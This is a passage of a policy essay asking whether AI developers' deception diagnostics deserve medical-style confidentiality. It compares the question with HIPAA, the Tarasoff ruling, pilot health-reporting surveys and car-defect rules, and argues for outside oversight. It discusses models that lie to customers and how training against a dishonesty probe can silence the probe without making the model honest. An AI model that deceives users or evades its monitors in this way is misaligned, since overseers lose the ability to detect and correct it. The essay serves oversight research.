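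None of the 43 published studies that Schulz and Scheuber examined met all three criteria. In one study, GPT-4 scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and less anxious after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies what a person would score after reading the same texts, and the models predicted the size and direction of both changes. GPT-4's scores could therefore come from an anxious model or from one that knows how anxious people answer questionnaires.

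Defenders of the comparison can cite *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which reports internal features for symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity, in 12 models. The researchers artificially raised one feature while a model answered 30 questions about its symptoms, and repeated this for 25 rounds. Related features rose too, and many stayed high for 25 rounds after the researchers stopped.

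This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it concerns what happens inside the model. But before answering each question, the model read its own previous answers to the other 29, and nothing else carried over between rounds. The gloom may have persisted through that text. If so, starting a new conversation would have removed it. Lee and colleagues discuss similar explanations and argue that these either complement their own explanation or fit the data less well.

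An overseer can find out whether the 200 flagged replies are false without settling this dispute over whether the model lies in the way a person does. The dispute matters only if a developer claims that its diagnostics deserve medical secrecy because they are psychiatric findings, and so far the evidence for that claim is poor.

### When doctors can break a confidence

Doctors normally need a patient's consent to tell outsiders about an illness. But the privacy rule under HIPAA, a US health-records law, lets hospitals share records for treatment and billing without asking each time. It also lets them give information to public health authorities that are legally authorized to collect it.

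HIPAA allows public health reports without requiring them, but state laws require many of them. Doctors and laboratories must report cases of diseases such as measles and tuberculosis to a health department, usually with the patient's name, so that officials can trace people who may have caught the disease. The states then send national authorities data without names, so the full details stay with the office that has to act on them.

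Another exception followed a murder in 1969. A student told his psychologist at a University of California hospital that he planned to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned the student and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that when a patient poses a serious danger of violence, therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which can mean warning the victim or the police. Some other states require a warning, while others only allow one.

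The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws had increased homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The figure is uncertain because the effect of these laws is hard to separate from everything else that affects murder rates.

A developer that claimed medical confidentiality for its diagnostics would also have to accept its exceptions. If its tests suggested that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, both the disease-reporting laws and the Tarasoff ruling would support telling an authority.

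### Whose secret is it?

Medical confidentiality exists because a patient whose diagnosis leaks may lose a job or friends, and patients who fear this may stay away from doctors. The doctor usually has little to gain from hiding the diagnosis.

An AI developer has a lot to gain from withholding a bad diagnostic result, because it owns the record and could lose customers for the system it sells. A closer human comparison is a football club that is selling a player and holds the only copy of his knee scans. A sensible buyer would not let the club choose which scans to hand over.

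A patient can also agree to disclosure or refuse it, whereas a model's consent means little if its developer can train it to agree.

The best reply is that medicine protects patients who can't consent. Parents decide for a baby, and a guardian may decide for someone in a coma, but the baby's records are still private. The developer could play the same role for its model. But a guardian must act in the patient's interest, and a court can replace one who has a conflict of interest. A company deciding whether to reveal that its own product is unsafe has an obvious conflict, so the comparison with guardians supports giving the decision to someone outside the company.

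The reply is stronger if AI systems come to have moral status. Chalmers thinks such systems might have privacy rights, which secrecy would then help protect. Even so, medical rules would not let the party that might be causing the harm keep it secret. Every US state requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, whatever the parents want. A similar rule for AI would send evidence of a model's suffering to an outside agency.

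It would also be hard to know which disclosures would hurt such a system. Chalmers warns that AI psychology may work quite differently from ours, and that applying human psychology to it may mislead us. People dislike others reading their medical records partly because it could embarrass them or put their jobs at risk. A conscious AI system might care about neither, or might object to something that wouldn't bother a person.

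### One finding, many copies

If a doctor finds a tumour in one patient, the patient's neighbour is no more likely to have one. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so if training has given the model a tendency to deceive, every copy has it. If the model in the opening example lied in 1% of its replies and gave customers 100 million similar replies a day, it would lie a million times a day.

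A defender of the comparison can answer that some medical findings also concern more than one person, since a genetic test on one person may reveal a risk to relatives. In 2020 an English court held that a hospital had to weigh a daughter's interest in learning about her father's Huntington's disease against his wish to keep it secret, although she lost her case. His diagnosis meant that she had a 50% chance of having inherited the disease. The case for secrecy weakens as a finding affects more people, and a finding about a popular model can affect millions.

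The defender could add that some findings about a model apply only to one conversation. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish between a state that disappears in a new conversation and one that survives because it is in the weights. GPT-4's higher anxiety scores were temporary, since only its input text had changed. *M-CARE* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting cases of AI misbehaviour, also separates faults that a new prompt might fix from those that may need retraining.

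An overseer should therefore check whether a finding still appears after a fresh start. But a temporary state can still matter to every user. If a common phrase makes one copy lie, it will probably make the others lie too, because the same weights determine how they all respond to it.

### Removing the sign but not the cause

Training a model against a probe that detects dishonesty can stop the probe from flagging the model without making the model more honest. Patients can hide symptoms, but they usually can't alter themselves to produce a normal brain scan.

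Medicine does have a similar problem, though. Extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign that a patient is more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives, and found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but made patients more likely to die. In its 1991 results, 63 of 755 patients taking those drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

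This is a good reply, because doctors can also mistake a better reading for a healthier patient. They discovered the mistake by comparing treated and untreated patients and counting deaths instead of irregular heartbeats. An AI developer could run a similar trial more easily by retraining one copy of the model to satisfy the probe, leaving an identical copy alone, and checking by some other method how often each one lies.

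Drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a new drug, whereas AI developers can usually retrain a model without testing whether the probe still works. A disclosure law could require developers to keep the earlier version so that an overseer could compare the two. Another reason to keep it, according to Behzadan and colleagues, is that correcting one fault in a complex system may cause a worse one.

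### Agreed criteria and follow-up studies

Psychiatrists largely agree on how to diagnose a disorder. For major depression, the DSM requires at least five of nine listed symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Researchers have also followed patients for years to learn who recovers and who relapses. By contrast, each AI developer chooses its own probe, threshold and definition of a lie. Developers often replace a model within months, so they have little time to learn whether a warning sign predicted anything.

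A defender of the comparison could reply that psychiatric diagnosis is less reliable than it looks. When two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in field trials of the DSM's fifth edition, their agreement on major depression had a kappa of only 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The DSM had no detailed criteria for most disorders until its third edition in 1980, so perhaps AI diagnostics are just at an earlier stage.

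Some researchers are trying to help AI diagnosis catch up with medicine. To test a catalogue of AI disorders, Watson and Hessami asked 12 colleagues to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions, choosing from three disorders each time. On average, participants chose the most common answer 83.8% of the time, but they would have done so nearly half the time by guessing. One pair of experts had a kappa of 0.70, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. These results don't show that the catalogue is more reliable than the DSM, because the clinicians who tested the DSM interviewed real patients and didn't choose from a list of three answers.

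*M-CARE* sorts its 20 cases by cause and gives a good medical reason for doing so. Malaria, typhoid and endocarditis (an infection of the heart) can cause the same pattern of fever but need different treatments. Similarly, 200 flags could come from a model that deceives people, an instruction to play a character or a faulty probe.

The lack of agreed criteria is a good reason not to fine a developer automatically when its flag count rises, and not to publish the count without an explanation, but it doesn't justify withholding the count from an overseer. Outside researchers can't check whether early signs predict later trouble without access to the records.

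### A survey of 3,765 pilots

One part of the comparison does carry over. People may avoid an examination if a bad result could end their career, just as a company may avoid a test that could reduce its sales. Pilots, who need a medical certificate to fly, are the best-documented example. StatPearls, a medical reference work, says airline pilots must renew theirs every 12 months, or every 6 months once they are over 40.

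A survey published in 2022 asked American pilots whether they had avoided healthcare for fear of losing that certificate. *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), an article by the airline pilots' union ALPA, reports that 2,111 of the 3,765 pilots (56.1%) said they had, and that 994 (26.8%) had misrepresented or withheld information. The second percentage seems to leave out some pilots who didn't answer the question.

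The same lead researcher later compared these results with a survey of 1,405 Canadian pilots and found a similar rate of 55% (Hoffman, Patel and colleagues, 2023, *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*). According to the paper, neither survey used a random sample. Practical Neurology's *airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study* says that respondents found the American survey through social media adverts and US Air Force clinics. Pilots with a grievance may have been keener to take part, while others may have been afraid to admit anything even anonymously. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 56%, and the Canadian result doesn't help much if its sample had the same bias.

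The headline figure also combines different kinds of pilots and behaviour. The sample included military, airline, corporate and private pilots. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* gives a rate of 72% for the military group, which had 264 members according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In that group, 55.5% had sought informal medical care, which could be as minor as asking a friend who is a doctor. More worryingly, 33.7% had flown with a new symptom they thought needed a medical evaluation.

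Still, the survey is useful evidence that compulsory examinations don't guarantee honest answers. An overseer who only asks a developer whether it has seen signs of deception has the same problem as an examiner who asks a pilot about depression, so reading the developer's logs would work better.

Removing the threat might also help. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, 28.3% of 1,220 pilots didn't want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. But 54.0% said they would report symptoms if a procedure ensured that reporting them wouldn't affect their careers. The pilots were predicting their own behavior, and some might change their minds when they had a real symptom to report.

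The examiner's manner may matter as well. In *Under-reporting of self-reported medical conditions in aviation*, Strand, Lystrup and Martinussen (2022) found a lower risk of under-reporting among pilots who saw their examiners as supportive or authoritative. Pilots may be more open with an examiner they respect, or healthy pilots may get on better with examiners.

### Fitness to fly, or a defective product?

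No regulator can promise every pilot that reporting symptoms will have no consequences. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. *Psychiatry and Fitness to Fly After Germanwings* reports that a doctor had diagnosed him with possible psychosis that month and recommended hospital treatment. Because of the rules then in force, his clinicians did not contact the German aviation authorities.

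A doctor treats patients, whereas an aviation medical examiner decides whether someone is safe to fly, which is much closer to an AI overseer's job. A pilot who fails the examination can sometimes get a special certificate after further review. Similarly, an AI regulator could let a developer use a model it has doubts about internally, but only with extra monitoring.

*Determining the Causes of Mental Health Issues in Airline Pilots* argues that pilots should be able to get psychiatric treatment without risking their licences. That policy is humane because pilots could otherwise lose their livelihoods. A model has no career to protect, and its developer doesn't deserve the same sympathy.

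The rules on defective products fit the developer's position better:

| | Doctor's office | Pilot's medical examination | Car defect report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might want to hide a bad result | The patient | The pilot | The manufacturer |
| How many units one finding covers | One person | One person | Often every car with the same part |
| Who usually decides what happens next | The patient | The aviation authority | The manufacturer, though the regulator can order a recall |

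American product-safety rules already combine compulsory disclosure with some secrecy. Carmakers have five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) once they determine that a vehicle has a safety defect. Larger carmakers also send data every quarter on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. For many other consumer products, a company normally has 24 hours to report a possible hazard to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The company can deny in its report that the product is defective, and the commission generally keeps the report confidential until it takes formal action or accepts a remedy.

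The General Motors ignition switch case shows how a manufacturer can still get round disclosure rules. The switch in some GM cars could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, about ten years after its engineers first noticed the problem, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2006 an engineer had approved a better switch without changing the part number, so investigators struggled to work out why newer cars were safer. The regulator, NHTSA, had considered investigating the airbag failures but decided not to.

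The five-day deadline didn't help, because it started only when GM determined that a defect existed. Under an AI law, the deadline should run from when a measurement crosses an agreed level, before the company has decided what the result means. Developers should also have to report changes to the model or the probe that could affect the reading. GM had changed a part without changing its number, and this requirement would expose a similar change to an AI system.

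Defect reporting mostly covers products that companies have already sold, so it may miss AI systems that a developer uses internally. A rule modelled on fitness to fly would cover internal use by requiring the developer to show an overseer the probe's results and error rates before that use began. If flags later rose sharply, the developer would have to report the rise within days, even if it believed the probe was at fault.
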